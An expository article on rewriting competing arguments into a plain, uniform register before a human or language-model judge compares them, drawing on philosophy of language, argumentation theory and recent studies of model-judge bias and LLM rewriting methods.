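# Rewriting Arguments into a Neutral Register Before They Are Judged

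## What is neutral rewriting, and what is it for?

Neutral rewriting is a way of preparing competing arguments before someone decides between them. A referee comparing two reports, or a language model scoring two answers, takes in the reasons and the prose together, and the prose can tip the decision. Giving every argument the same plain prose first is meant to ensure that any difference the judge then finds comes from the reasons. The procedure has three steps:

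1. Collect the competing arguments on a question.
2. Have a rewriter put all of them into one register.
3. Show the judge only the rewrites, with no originals, names or labels attached.

Research on model judges already includes something close to the second step. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in models that compare answers in pairs, first collected a model's own reply to each question without showing it the candidate answers. The study then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite both candidate answers in the style of that reply while keeping their meaning. This gave both answers the same style, but it was a model's usual style rather than a deliberately plain one. The texts were also answers to questions, which need not contain an argument.

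### Terms

An argument here is a claim together with the reasons someone gives for it. A register is a style of writing suited to some purpose, such as the legal wording of contracts. The neutral register is plain and uniform, and avoids emotive, ornamental and personally distinctive wording. The rewriter is the person or model that puts the original arguments into this register, and the judge is the person or model that compares or scores the arguments. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which concerns a plan to supervise AI systems by having them argue opposite sides of a question, uses "judge" similarly, for the human, AI or combination of the two that makes the final decision.

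In an invented example, a parent writes to a town council: "How many more children have to be hurt before you close Mill Street? Injuries fell from nine to four during last spring's trial closure, and the weather probably had little to do with it." A neutral version might read: "The council should close Mill Street. Injuries fell from nine to four during last spring's trial closure. The weather probably had little to do with the fall."

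The content of an argument is its claims, reasons, evidence, inferential links and stated degrees of confidence. The rewrite keeps the figures, the stance (the side the letter takes) and the word "probably". Dropping "probably" to make the sentence plainer would change the content. The rewrite has arguably lost some content, since the parent's opening question implied that delay will lead to more injuries and the neutral version doesn't mention delay.

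An argument's strength is how well its reasons support its conclusion, regardless of whom it persuades. Its persuasiveness is how far it actually moves its readers. The letter is not a very strong argument, because nine injuries and four injuries are small counts and one spring is a short trial, and it would be no stronger if it persuaded the whole council. A strong argument may also fail to persuade. Cardiff University's *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* (2025) points out that giving other people the evidence that convinced you frequently fails, and that one possible reason is the mass of contrary evidence they already hold.

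Instructions for a rewriter should distinguish an argument's reasons from its rhetoric. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) studies how far researchers can control a model's writing style by adjusting its internal activity. Its prompt for neutral paraphrases asks for a "simple, neutral style" without figurative language, emotional tone or "persuasive elements". This describes the neutral register well enough for most prose, but it is risky for arguments. Good evidence is also persuasive, so a rewriter who took the instruction literally would delete the reasons along with the rhetoric.

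### Where the idea comes from

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the procedure for human readers, and his reasoning began with religion and art. Candles, music, fine buildings and charismatic leaders stir strong feelings in a congregation, and respected people explain those feelings as the work of God. Hanson thought that a film with a political moral works similarly. Admired people say the audience was moved by the truth of the film's message, but most of what moved them has no bearing on whether the message is true. He extended the point to essays and academic papers, which may contain logical arguments but also carry a style, the author's charisma and status, and hints about who is on the author's side.

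Hanson doubted that readers correct for all this, even if they believe they do. One reason was that people show so little interest in how accurate their pundits are. For questions that future observations will settle, he pointed to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. For other questions, he suggested that one neutral writer per subject present all the arguments in the same style, which would give readers a better chance of reaching conclusions by the logic. He based his case on analogy and everyday observation and offered no experiment.

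The proposal can be dated only roughly. A reader's comment on it cites *The profession's disdain for "fine writing"*, a blog entry of 13 May 2012, so the comment is no older than that, but the proposal itself could be somewhat earlier or later. The entry is also somewhat relevant to the subject, because it recounts how James Boswell filed a brief that Samuel Johnson had helped him write, and the judge told him that excellent writing was wasted effort. Hanson worries that people who feel sure style has no effect on them may be wrong about themselves.

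Other readers thought that Wikipedia, or a news magazine in which one writer summarises the week's opinions, was already close to what Hanson wanted. Some objected, one of them arguing that a uniform style loses expressive power. Another objection is that hiding the author removes useful evidence. Readers who cannot easily assess an argument use its author's standing as a clue, and good arguers do tend to have better arguments. How much this matters depends on the judge. A layperson choosing between two epidemiologists loses real information when the names are removed, while a third epidemiologist who can check the reasoning loses much less.

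The second origin of neutral rewriting is authorship obfuscation, which means altering a text to hide its author's identity without changing its meaning. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) includes it in a study of self-preference, a model judge's tendency to favour its own outputs.

### Rhetorical appeal and source cues

Neutral rewriting therefore has two aims. It should remove rhetorical appeal, meaning wording that moves a reader without supporting the conclusion, and source cues, meaning features of a text from which a judge can infer who or what wrote it. Hanson wanted both. Someone designing a rewriting procedure has to treat these aims separately, because a procedure can achieve one without the other. If a rewriter put two arguments into the same florid style, the judge might have no idea who wrote either of them, but the style could still sway the judge. A perfectly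 plain rewrite with the author's name at the top would remove the rhetorical appeal but still reveal the source.

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) pursues the second aim on sentences from peer reviews. Under its rewriting prompt, a model must preserve the critique in full and remove "every stylistic signal that reveals authorship", human or AI. The model must write 12 to 25 words and avoid the first person, abbreviations and emphatic adjectives. Some of these rules would also serve the first aim, since emphatic adjectives put pressure on the reader as well as reveal a writer's habits. But the prompt also forbids modal hedges, such as "probably" in the Mill Street letter. Under a stricter version of the prompt, advice to add ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributed) becomes a statement that the reviewed paper has none. This may be harmless when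 the purpose is to find out who contributed an idea, but if the argument is a recommendation, the rewrite removes its conclusion.

Source cues can also appear outside the prose. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial model judges scored blog posts under true, false and missing attributions. The label "Claude" raised scores, while "Gemini" lowered them. However, language models had written the posts, so the judges might also have been responding to familiar prose. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) removes that possibility in its first experiment, where a human wrote every text and only the filename varied. Some bias remained, but it was weaker than in earlier work and had no clear direction. Rewriting a text doesn't change its filename, so the third step has to remove everything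 except the rewritten text.

### How much presentation can matter

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five language models as judges on pairs of answers with the same content. One answer in each pair used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type, and the other was in plain prose. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. Two people also read 30 of the pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use.

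| Judge | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Chose prose (30 pairs) | Bias score (50 pairs, both orders) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, combined | 57% | 43% | not measured |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | +0.10 |

The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and +1 means markdown every time. People preferred the markdown answer 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers had little effect on the judges. When Soumik showed them two identical answers, their preference for either position was at most 0.04.

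The human evidence in this comparison is weak. The two annotators, one of them Soumik, agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is about what coin-flipping would produce. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is far above that. Llama's 73% is only slightly above it, but Llama chose prose only 3% of the time, so when it picked a side, it picked markdown in about 96% of cases.

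These numbers measure the effect of formatting. Soumik did not vary emotive wording or compare formal with casual prose, and his answer pairs covered mathematics, coding, factual recall, creative writing and instruction following, so applying the results to arguments is an extrapolation. The preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time in mathematics, but their scores fell to +0.25 and 0.00 respectively in creative writing. Soumik acknowledges that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read, in which case part of the preference is reasonable. He ran the tests between April and June 2025, so the figures describe older models. They still show that a change that doesn't alter the content can decide a model's verdict. Soumik recommends normalising formatting before judging or telling the judge to disregard it.

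### What rewriting adds to the score

Rewriting removes one kind of error and may introduce another. Let s be the score a text deserves and e the error that rewriting adds to it. The judge then gives the rewritten argument A a score of sA + eA, and the rewritten argument B a score of sB + eB. The judged difference between them is

(sA − sB) + (eA − eB)

The first bracket is what the judge is supposed to find. The second is differential error, meaning rewriting error that helps or harms one competing argument more than the other. (The formula sets aside mistakes that the judge would make anyway.)

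Suppose A deserves 7 points and B deserves 6. If the rewriter's flat prose lowers both scores by 2, the judge sees 5 and 4, and A still wins by one because the equal errors cancel. If the rewriting lowers A's score by 2 and B's by only half a point, the judge sees 5 and 5.5, and B wins. In general, when A deserves to win, the verdict flips if the error in B's score minus the error in A's (eB − eA) is larger than the lead A deserves (sA − sB), so a small difference in error is enough to decide a close contest.

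An error shared by both arguments cancels only when the judge compares them. An editor who accepts every argument that scores above 6 would wrongly reject A in both versions of the example. Treating both arguments alike also doesn't guarantee equal error. For example, a rewriter that halves the strength of every argument turns scores of 8 and 4 into 4 and 2. The better argument loses 4 points and the worse one loses 2, so their order stays the same but the gap between them shrinks by half.

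Differences in length can cause differential error. Soumik also gave his judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with more words but no new facts. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer version (a score of +0.44 on the same kind of scale), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter (−0.12). A rewriter that condensed A and left B wordy could therefore hurt A with one judge and help it with another, even if it kept every reason on both sides.

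Anyone relying on the procedure has to ask whether the rewrite keeps the content and strength of each argument, and whether the rewriter favours a side. These questions need separate answers. A rewriter could weaken every argument by the same 2 points and leave each comparison correct, while producing texts that no author would accept as a statement of their case. Another could keep almost everything but drop a single "probably" from one side, which could be enough to decide a close comparison in that side's favour.

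## What can be changed in an argument without changing what it says?

Neutral rewriting is based on the assumption that a rewriter can remove an argument's tone without changing its content. Philosophers and argument theorists have distinguished tone from content for about two centuries, usually for purposes other than blind judging, and they have drawn the distinction in different ways.

### Thought and tone

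In notes from 1897 and 1906, collected as *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, the German logician Gottlob Frege called the part of a sentence's meaning that can be true or false the "thought", and the rest "colouring". Philosophers writing in English often call colouring "tone". *Two misconstruals of Frege’s theory of colouring* (Sander, 2019) quotes one of Frege's examples: "This dog howled the whole night" and "This cur howled the whole night". A speaker who says "cur" shows contempt for the dog, but this doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

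Frege also supplied a test, by which two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts either one must at once accept the other. Active and passive versions of a sentence pass this test. Adding "probably" fails it, since a person can accept that a policy will probably save lives without accepting that it will. A rewriter who follows Frege can therefore turn passive sentences into active ones.

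But this test is too permissive for arguments. Frege counted "but" as colouring, because it only hints at a contrast, so his test allows replacing it with "and". Suppose a councillor says that a scheme is costly but saves lives. Listeners can tell from "but" that she thinks the lives outweigh the cost, which they could not tell from "and". Frege held that which distinctions are essential depends on one's purpose, and his purpose was logic. A judge has to follow how an author weighs reasons, so the content of an argument must include some links that Frege left out of the thought.

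Reports of other people's beliefs raise a further problem, which Sander describes without trying to solve. If "dog" and "cur" have the same sense, then "Anna believes that dogs are adorable" and "Anna believes that curs are adorable" should be interchangeable, but it seems Anna could hold one belief without the other. A rewriter should therefore be cautious about neutralising words inside a report of someone's views.

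### Names that contain a verdict

Frege considered the objection that "cur" contains a whole extra thought, namely that the speaker has a poor opinion of the dog, and he rejected it. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in *A Table of the Springs of Action* (1817), had already taken the opposite view. He sorted names for human motives into neutral, eulogistic (approving) and dyslogistic (disapproving) ones. Every approving or disapproving name, he argued, contains at least one entire proposition, which is a judgement that the thing named is good or bad. These are some of the names he listed for two motives:

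| Motive | Neutral | Eulogistic | Dyslogistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desire for food and drink | hunger, thirst | no proper name | gluttony, greediness |
| Desire for wealth | no single word | economy, frugality, thrift | parsimony, stinginess, avarice |

Names in the same row are not always interchangeable. Bentham noticed that "frugality" refers to keeping wealth, not acquiring it, so replacing "avarice" with "frugality" would change the subject as well as the tone. Replacing "gluttony" with "hunger" would drop the claim that someone wants too much. Neutral names are also scarce, so a rewriter will often need a phrase where the author used one word. Bentham's explanation for the scarcity was that people seldom mention a motive without wanting their listeners to approve or disapprove of it.

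Bentham thought that a judgement hidden inside a name persuades people more easily than the same judgement stated openly, though he offered no experiment. If he was right, this suggests that the rewriter should state the judgement openly when the author's conclusion depends on it, so that the judge can question it, and can otherwise leave it out. This advice is harder to apply to words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once.

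### Restating someone else's view

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess wrote rules for people who are arguing with each other. Naess, in *Gandhian Nonviolent Verbal Communication*, lists six:

1. Keep to the point.
2. Do not slant your account of other people's views.
3. Do not exploit ambiguity.
4. Do not attribute consequences to opponents that they reject.
5. Do not slant reports of what you have observed.
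6. Present the matter in a neutral way and in a neutral setting.

He put scornful wording under the sixth rule, because phrases such as "a hypocrite like Mr. H" strengthen a speaker's position without adding a reason. He admitted that no clear border separates acceptable from unacceptable influences of this kind. By his account, about ninety thousand people used the rules in small groups at Norwegian universities between 1941 and around 1993.

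The second rule applies most directly to a rewriter. Naess imagines a survey of the arguments for and against a claim, in which a report replaces one person's statement. The report is acceptable if it preserves the force of the view, meaning both its tenability (how acceptable the reason is) and its relevance (how strongly it bears on the conclusion). In his example, someone says that men are better suited than women to be bishops, and an opponent reports this as the view that every man would make a better bishop than any woman. The reported view is much less tenable than the original, because one capable woman and one incapable man would refute it.

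That report would also fail Frege's test. But so would every summary, since a summary leaves things out and a reader could accept it without accepting the full text. Naess's rule allows summaries, because he accepted that a much shorter report will diverge from the original and asked only that the divergence not be biased. This is close to asking for low differential error. Naess worried about reports that weaken a view. For judging, his rule should also cover reports that strengthen one, because a rewriter who strengthens a poor argument misleads the judge just as much.

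### Four operations for reconstructing an argument

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a theory of argument called pragma-dialectics, which treats an argumentative text as an attempt to settle a difference of opinion by reasonable means. Before evaluating a text, the analyst compares it with an ideal discussion and reconstructs whatever bears on settling the disagreement. Van Rees (1996), in *Accounting for transformations in the dialectical reconstruction of argumentative discourse*, defines the four operations involved:

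- Deletion leaves out material that has no bearing on the disagreement, such as a digression. Such material gives no reason for or against the standpoint, so the evaluator can do without it.
- Addition writes out relevant points that the author left implicit, such as an unstated premise. An evaluator can't easily assess a premise that nobody has stated.
- Substitution rewords a passage so that its function is clear, for example by turning a rhetorical question into a claim. The evaluator needs to know whether a sentence is a claim, a reason or a reply to an objection.
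- Permutation rearranges the material into the order in which an ideal discussion would settle the matter. Authors often give reasons before or after the claims they support, and the new order makes the connections easier to follow.

Van Rees stresses that every reconstruction is an abstraction, which is legitimate given the analyst's purpose. The result is an overview of the argument's standpoints, structure, and stated and unstated premises. A neutral rewrite is continuous prose that a judge reads in place of the original, so supplying a missing premise is much riskier, because the judge will take it for the author's own. Naess's fourth rule also applies here. He held that every living being has intrinsic value, and critics took this to imply that killing any living being is unjustifiable, which he denied. A rewriter who added that implication would attribute to him a view he rejected.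 The safest policy is to add only what the author's own words convey.

### An example: presumed consent

Under presumed consent, the law treats adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have opted out. The two arguments below, their authors and the figures in them are invented. Ruth supports the policy:

> Every day someone on the transplant waiting list dies, robbed of years of life because a willing donor never got round to filling in a wretched form. Seven in ten adults say they would donate, but only three in ten have registered. Presumed consent would probably save some of these patients, because the organs of people who simply forgot would no longer go to waste, and anyone who objects could still opt out. How much longer will our spineless ministers dither?

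Martin opposes it:

> I have great respect for the supporters of presumed consent, whose concern for patients does them credit. Consent, however, is something a person gives, and someone who stays silent may never have thought about the matter. Some people would therefore become donors without having agreed to it. It follows, if I may say so, that the public would lose its trust in doctors, and we would end up with fewer organs than we have today.

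A neutral version of Ruth's argument:

> The government should introduce presumed consent now. Every day someone on the transplant waiting list dies who would have lived years longer if a willing donor had registered. Seven in ten adults say they would donate, but only three in ten have registered. Presumed consent would probably save some of these patients, because hospitals could use the organs of willing people who forgot to register. Anyone who objects could still opt out.

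A neutral version of Martin's:

> The government should not introduce presumed consent. Consent is something a person gives, and someone who stays silent may never have thought about the matter. Some people would therefore become donors without agreeing to it, so the public would lose its trust in doctors and fewer organs would be available than today.

The table gives the reason for each choice.

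| Original wording | Function | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Every day" | claim about frequency | kept |
| "robbed of years of life" | presupposes that the patient would have lived longer and had a right to those years | longer life stated, right left out |
| "wretched" | tone | deleted |
| "never got round to", "simply forgot" | claim that donors forgot and were not reluctant | "forgot to register" |
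| "but only three in ten" | contrast that shows the problem | kept |
| "probably" | degree of confidence | kept |
| "because" | inferential link | kept |
| "go to waste" | claim that organs go unused, with disapproval | "hospitals could use" |
| "How much longer…?" | recommendation | "should introduce… now" |
| "spineless", "dither" | tone, and a complaint about delay that supports nothing else | deleted |
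| "great respect", "does them credit", "if I may say so" | courtesy | deleted |
| "however" | contrast with the compliment | deleted with the compliment |
| "may never have thought" | degree of confidence | kept |
| "therefore", "It follows" | inferential links | kept |

Softening Ruth's "every day" to "often" would correct her claim instead of restating it, even if the phrase looks like a figure of speech. If she is exaggerating, the judge should be able to hold that against her.

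"Robbed" is the hardest word to rewrite in either text. It presupposes, or takes for granted, that the patients would have lived longer and that those years were rightfully theirs. The neutral version states the first claim because Ruth's case needs it, and leaves out the second because the rest of her reasoning works without it. Martin could fairly complain that the rewriter may have removed Ruth's weakest claim, since whether patients have any right to other people's organs is arguably part of the dispute. But stating that claim in full would also introduce an error, because it would suggest that she rests her case on it.

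Martin's argument has a gap at "It follows". He gives some reason to think that people would become donors without agreeing to it, but none to think that the public would then stop trusting doctors, or that donations would fall. A rewriter could hide the gap by changing "It follows that" to "Also", which would turn a bad inference into a separate prediction, or by adding "People would resent this", which would supply part of the missing step. The neutral version keeps the gap, but removes the good manners that distracted from it and the insults that distracted from Ruth's reasons.

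### Where tone and content are hard to separate

One of Martin's two uses of "may" limits his claim, and the other is politeness. The wording often doesn't show which kind a hedge is. A junior doctor who tells a consultant that "perhaps the dose is too high" might have no doubt about it. Van Rees argues that analysts need to consider the social side of a discussion, especially how participants maintain a balance of status, to justify their reconstructions. A rewriter may therefore need to know who was addressing whom, even though the judge must not. If the rewriter can't tell why a hedge is there, keeping it at least preserves what the author wrote. Replacing it with a number is worse because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, the meaning of words such as "very" and "dangerous" shifts with the speaker's mood and recent experience. A rewriter who turned "very likely" into "90% likely"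 would be inventing precision.

A rewriter has to replace an ironic statement with the claim the writer intends. Suppose Ruth had written, "Another splendid year for the ministry: 400 dead on the waiting list." Removing the tone but keeping the literal claim would turn her criticism of the ministry into praise. Misreading the irony would also reverse her stance.

Rhetorical questions need a similar substitution, and some have more than one plausible answer. "Who would refuse a dying child a kidney?" could mean that nobody would refuse or that nobody should. For ambiguous statements, Naess recommends trying the more acceptable reading first, unless there is conclusive evidence for the other. A rewriter can do the same with rhetorical questions, but has to do it for both sides to avoid favouring one.

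A metaphor can contain part of the argument. "The waiting list is ballooning" means only that the list is growing fast. But if Martin had written that a body is not a warehouse for the state to raid, he would have been arguing by analogy that taking organs without consent is wrong for the same reason as taking goods without permission. The rewriter would have to state that comparison. A useful check is whether an opponent could answer the argument by attacking the comparison. Attacking the comparison to a balloon wouldn't answer any argument about the waiting list, but Ruth might reply to Martin that the owner of a warehouse still needs the goods, while a dead person doesn't need a kidney.

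Word order and small words can show how reasons fit together. In *Indicators of independent and interdependent arguments* (1996), Snoeck Henkemans analyses "anyway" and "even". When someone turns down a room because it is too expensive "and anyway, I don't like it", "anyway" marks the dislike as a separate reason, which still counts if the rent turns out to be fair. Other reasons depend on each other. If a couple say they had to eat out because they had no food at home and the shops were shut, the lack of food does little to support their claim if the shops were in fact open. If a rewriter deleted "anyway" as filler, a judge could think that disproving the point about rent was enough to refute the argument.

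"Even" usually marks the strongest reason. To show that Mary speaks quite a few languages, someone might say that she speaks English, French and even Chinese. If English is her native language, "French, Chinese and even English" sounds wrong, because English is the least impressive of the three. This limits permutation. A pragma-dialectical analyst can safely rearrange reasons because the overview records how they are connected, but in rewritten prose, the order and words like "even" may be the only record of those connections.

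### Neutral wording still takes a side

Ruth's neutral version is as plainly an argument for presumed consent as her original was. Encyclopedias are meant to be neutral in a different sense. Sanger (2015), whose neutrality policy for the online encyclopedia Nupedia became Wikipedia's, wrote in an essay for Ballotpedia that a neutral text takes no position on a disputed question, not even a moderate one. Readers should be unable to tell which side the author is on.

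The rewriter should not favor Ruth or Martin, but should let each of them take a side. Applying Sanger's standard to each argument separately would spoil the neutral rewrite. Sanger wants controversial claims attributed to a source, so "Consent is something a person gives" would become "Opponents hold that consent is something a person gives", and Martin would seem less sure than he is. Sanger also wants each side represented by its best arguments and evidence. That is sensible for an encyclopedia entry on presumed consent, but here the rewriter would have to repair Martin's inference, and the judge would then score the rewriter's argument instead of Martin's.

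### The cost in expressive power

The reader who told Hanson that a uniform style loses expressive power argued that writers have different abilities, so the strongest versions of their arguments will be in different styles. A shared style would therefore be mediocre, unless a single great writer who understood every point of view wrote everything. The same reader suggested that legal prose exists partly to provide a neutral, mediocre style. Hanson answered that he needed only one writer per issue, but that writer would still have only one set of abilities.

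Another reader accepted that rewriting loses something. This reader thought a rewrite should extract what matters for a decision (models, evidence, predictions, and the pros and cons of policies) and could discard the rhetoric and the signals to allies. The objector replied that you can't simply extract information from prose, because writers use words to evoke ideas in readers, and much of what they communicate is tacit.

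The reply that the loss is acceptable works well for Ruth, because her figures and her reasoning about forgetful donors are as clear without "wretched" and "spineless". It works less well when expressive power helps readers understand a reason, rather than only feel its force. A philosopher might need a carefully chosen story to show readers that silence differs from consent. A flat summary could state the distinction correctly and still leave the judge unable to grasp it. An argument built on two statistics would lose almost nothing from being rewritten, so rewriting both arguments would favour the statistical one.

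## How is the rewriting done?

A rewriter can replace a few words, edit one sentence at a time, paraphrase the whole text, or reduce it to a list of bare claims. Methods that change more of the text remove more rhetoric and more traces of the author, but they also give the rewriter more chances to alter the argument.

### Replacing a few words

The lightest method replaces or deletes loaded words and changes nothing else. If a rewriter only deleted "wretched" and "spineless" from Ruth's argument for presumed consent, her reasons, their order and her connecting words would stay the same. Researchers have also tried swapping only two words for synonyms to stop model judges from favouring their own answers.

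Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, tested several rewriters on 225 online arguments that annotators had marked as inappropriate for a debate, for example because they were abusive or hard to follow. One was CoEdIT, a language model built for editing text. Its "neutral" setting kept most of the original words and style, and its output scored 0.88 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. However, an automatic classifier labelled only 30% of the rewrites as appropriate.

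Even a light edit can seriously distort an argument by making it claim more than its evidence supports. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to do this deliberately to a scientific sentence, using a single edit that keeps the register, the facts and roughly the same length. In Ruth's argument, changing "would probably save some of these patients" to "would probably save these patients" is an edit of this kind. A rewriter could easily make it by accident while trimming, and someone who checked only the figures and the tone would miss it.

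### Editing one sentence at a time

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) give a model an argument with numbered sentences. The model must find every inappropriate part of each sentence and supply a replacement for it, with a reason from a fixed list. The reasons are toxic emotions, missing commitment (not taking the issue seriously, or not being open to other people's arguments), missing intelligibility, and a catch-all category that includes severe spelling errors.

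Rewriting one sentence at a time removes insults, words in capitals and tangled grammar, and it mostly preserves the order of the author's reasons. A person can also check each edit against one sentence of the original. The main danger is that the rewriter may delete linking words such as "anyway" and "therefore", which can look like filler when each sentence is read alone.

According to the 2026 paper, sentence edits may not fix an argument that needs reorganising. This is a drawback in a writing assistant but mostly an advantage for blind judging, because reorganising a muddled argument would improve it before it was judged.

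### Paraphrasing the whole text

A full paraphrase can change syntax and sentence length as well as vocabulary, so it can remove habits that word replacement leaves behind. Its effect on the content depends heavily on the instructions. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) includes a careful prompt for rewriting consumer complaints with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model must preserve every fact, request and allegation, along with the "strength and certainty" of each claim, and must not add evidence or legal references. A second instruction sets the style to plain, formal or simple.

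Most of this prompt would work well for arguments, but two of its plain-style rules would not. The first puts events in chronological order, which is sensible for a complaint about a bank but could separate a reason from the claim it supports. The second asks for a calm and polite tone, but politeness is the kind of thing a neutral rewriter had to delete from Martin's argument.

A paraphrasing model may also change arguments in ways its instructions don't mention. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, discusses earlier findings that models write in a more positive tone than people do, and suggests this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it. It also suggests that models may favor texts of certain lengths and change them less, in which case they would rewrite two arguments of different lengths to different degrees.

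### Reducing the text to bare claims

The heaviest method breaks an argument into separate claims and shows the judge only the list. It removes almost everything an author can do with prose, including emphasis and rhythm. Martin's argument against presumed consent would become:

1. The government should not introduce presumed consent.
2. Consent is something a person gives.
3. Someone who stays silent may never have thought about the matter.
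4. Some people would become donors without agreeing to it.
5. The public would lose its trust in doctors.
6. Fewer organs would be available than today.

The list omits the original's "therefore" and "so", which makes it harder for the judge to see Martin's weak inference about trust. The same change would put an author with good inferences at a disadvantage.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) uses a related format to test whether models can work out the structure of a debate. Its source data record whether one argument supports or attacks another. The study removes those records and gives the model numbered arguments in their original order. Each argument keeps its full wording, which leaves some clues to the links. A list of bare claims removes many of those clues too. A rewriter who wants a list could state the links in it, for example by adding "Martin infers this from 4" to the fifth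 item.

### Two prompts and their effects

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, the study of peer reviews, tests whether a program can identify who contributed the idea in a review sentence (a human, an AI or both) when the wording no longer reveals the writer. GPT-4o rewrote the test sentences with a prompt that neutralises style, then rewrote the results with a second prompt that reduces each sentence to its core idea or observation.

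The table lists the main published rules and the share of sentences that showed each feature at each stage. The figures come from the part of the test set that GPT-4o generated.

| Feature | First prompt | Second prompt | Before | After first | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modal hedges | forbidden | forbidden | 23.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Passive voice | forbidden | forbidden | 13.9% | 3.2% | 8.9% |
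| Formal openers and transitions | forbidden | forbidden | 10.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First person | forbidden | forbidden | 7.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Emphatic adjectives | forbidden | not listed | 6.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Abbreviations | forbidden | not listed | 3.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suggestions | not listed | forbidden | not measured | 21.0% | 16.5% |
| Evaluative stance (measured by negative terms) | not listed | forbidden | not measured | 13.0% | 7.7% |
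| Comparisons | not listed | forbidden | not measured | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Numbered references, such as to a table | not listed | forbidden | not measured | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Words per sentence | 12–25 | 12–18 | 22.5 on average | 21.7 | 18.7 |

The first prompt also forbids informal punctuation. Nearly a quarter of the original sentences contained a modal hedge, so either prompt would remove many expressions of how confident the writer is if applied to arguments. The second prompt's ban on evaluative stance would harm a moral argument even more. "It is wrong to take organs without permission" is an evaluation, so a rewriter who followed the rule could report only that someone takes organs without permission.

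GPT-4o followed some rules better than others. It removed almost every hedge, but 16.5% of the sentences still contained suggestions after a prompt that banned them, and the average sentence was longer than the 18-word maximum. Passive voice became more common again under the second prompt. Anyone who uses a prompt like this has to check the output to know which rules the rewriter followed.

The rewriting made the programs much less accurate. The study measures accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines how often a program's labels are right with how many cases of each label it finds. On sentences from GPT-4o, the study's own program, InsightShield, fell from 93.6 to 79.2 after the first prompt and to 67.2 after both. Its strongest competitor, RACE, fell from 85.7 to 75.9 and then to 65.9. Results were similar for other models, with InsightShield ending at 66.3 on text from Gemini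 and 68.5 on text from DeepSeek. A program that always answered "human" would score about 40 on the GPT-4o set, so the sentences still held a good deal of usable information after both prompts.

The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of stylistic shortcuts. That probably explains much of it, but the second prompt also deleted recommendations and comparisons, which may have been real evidence of where an idea came from. The programs had also trained on sentences that weren't neutralised, so the new style was unfamiliar. The researchers rewrote the machine-written sentences but not the human reviews. Neutral rewriting would change both competing texts, so these scores don't measure how well it would hide an author.

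### Training a rewriter to balance two aims

A prompt gives a model instructions but no way to learn from its mistakes. Ziegenbein and colleagues in 2024 used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and adjusts so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They started with Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, and asked it to make each argument more appropriate with only minimal changes. The score for a rewrite was

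r = a × similarity + (1 − a) × appropriateness

Similarity measures how close the rewrite is to the original by comparing a language model's representations of their words in context. Appropriateness is a score from a classifier trained on human labels. Both range from 0 to 1, and the weight *a*, also between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts.

Suppose a cautious rewrite scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.3 for appropriateness, while a bold one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If *a* is 0.6, the cautious rewrite scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.60. If *a* is 0.4, the bold one scores higher, 0.70 to 0.54. Training repeats this choice thousands of times, so changing *a* slightly can produce a very different rewriter.

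The full reward subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β × log(p_trained / p_start)

Here p_trained and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model assign to the rewrite, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the model towards strange text that the classifier scores highly. Ziegenbein and colleagues set β to about 0.0019. If training made every word of a 100-word rewrite three times as likely, the penalty would be about 0.2, which is enough to cancel a sizeable gain in r.

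The researchers trained four models with settings of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. These must be weights on appropriateness, since the model trained at 1 ignored similarity, although the paper's formula applies the setting to similarity. They also hired five native English speakers to rewrite the same arguments.

| Rewriter | Weight on appropriateness | Accepted by classifier | Similarity (0–1) | Meaning kept, human rating (1–5) | Average human rank (1 best, 6 worst) |
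| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca, prompt only | none | 62% | 0.62 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Trained | 0.4 | 37% | 0.81 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Trained | 0.5 | 83% | 0.47 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Trained | 0.6 | 93% | 0.36 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Trained | 1 | 96% | 0.25 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human writers | none | 77% | 0.39 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

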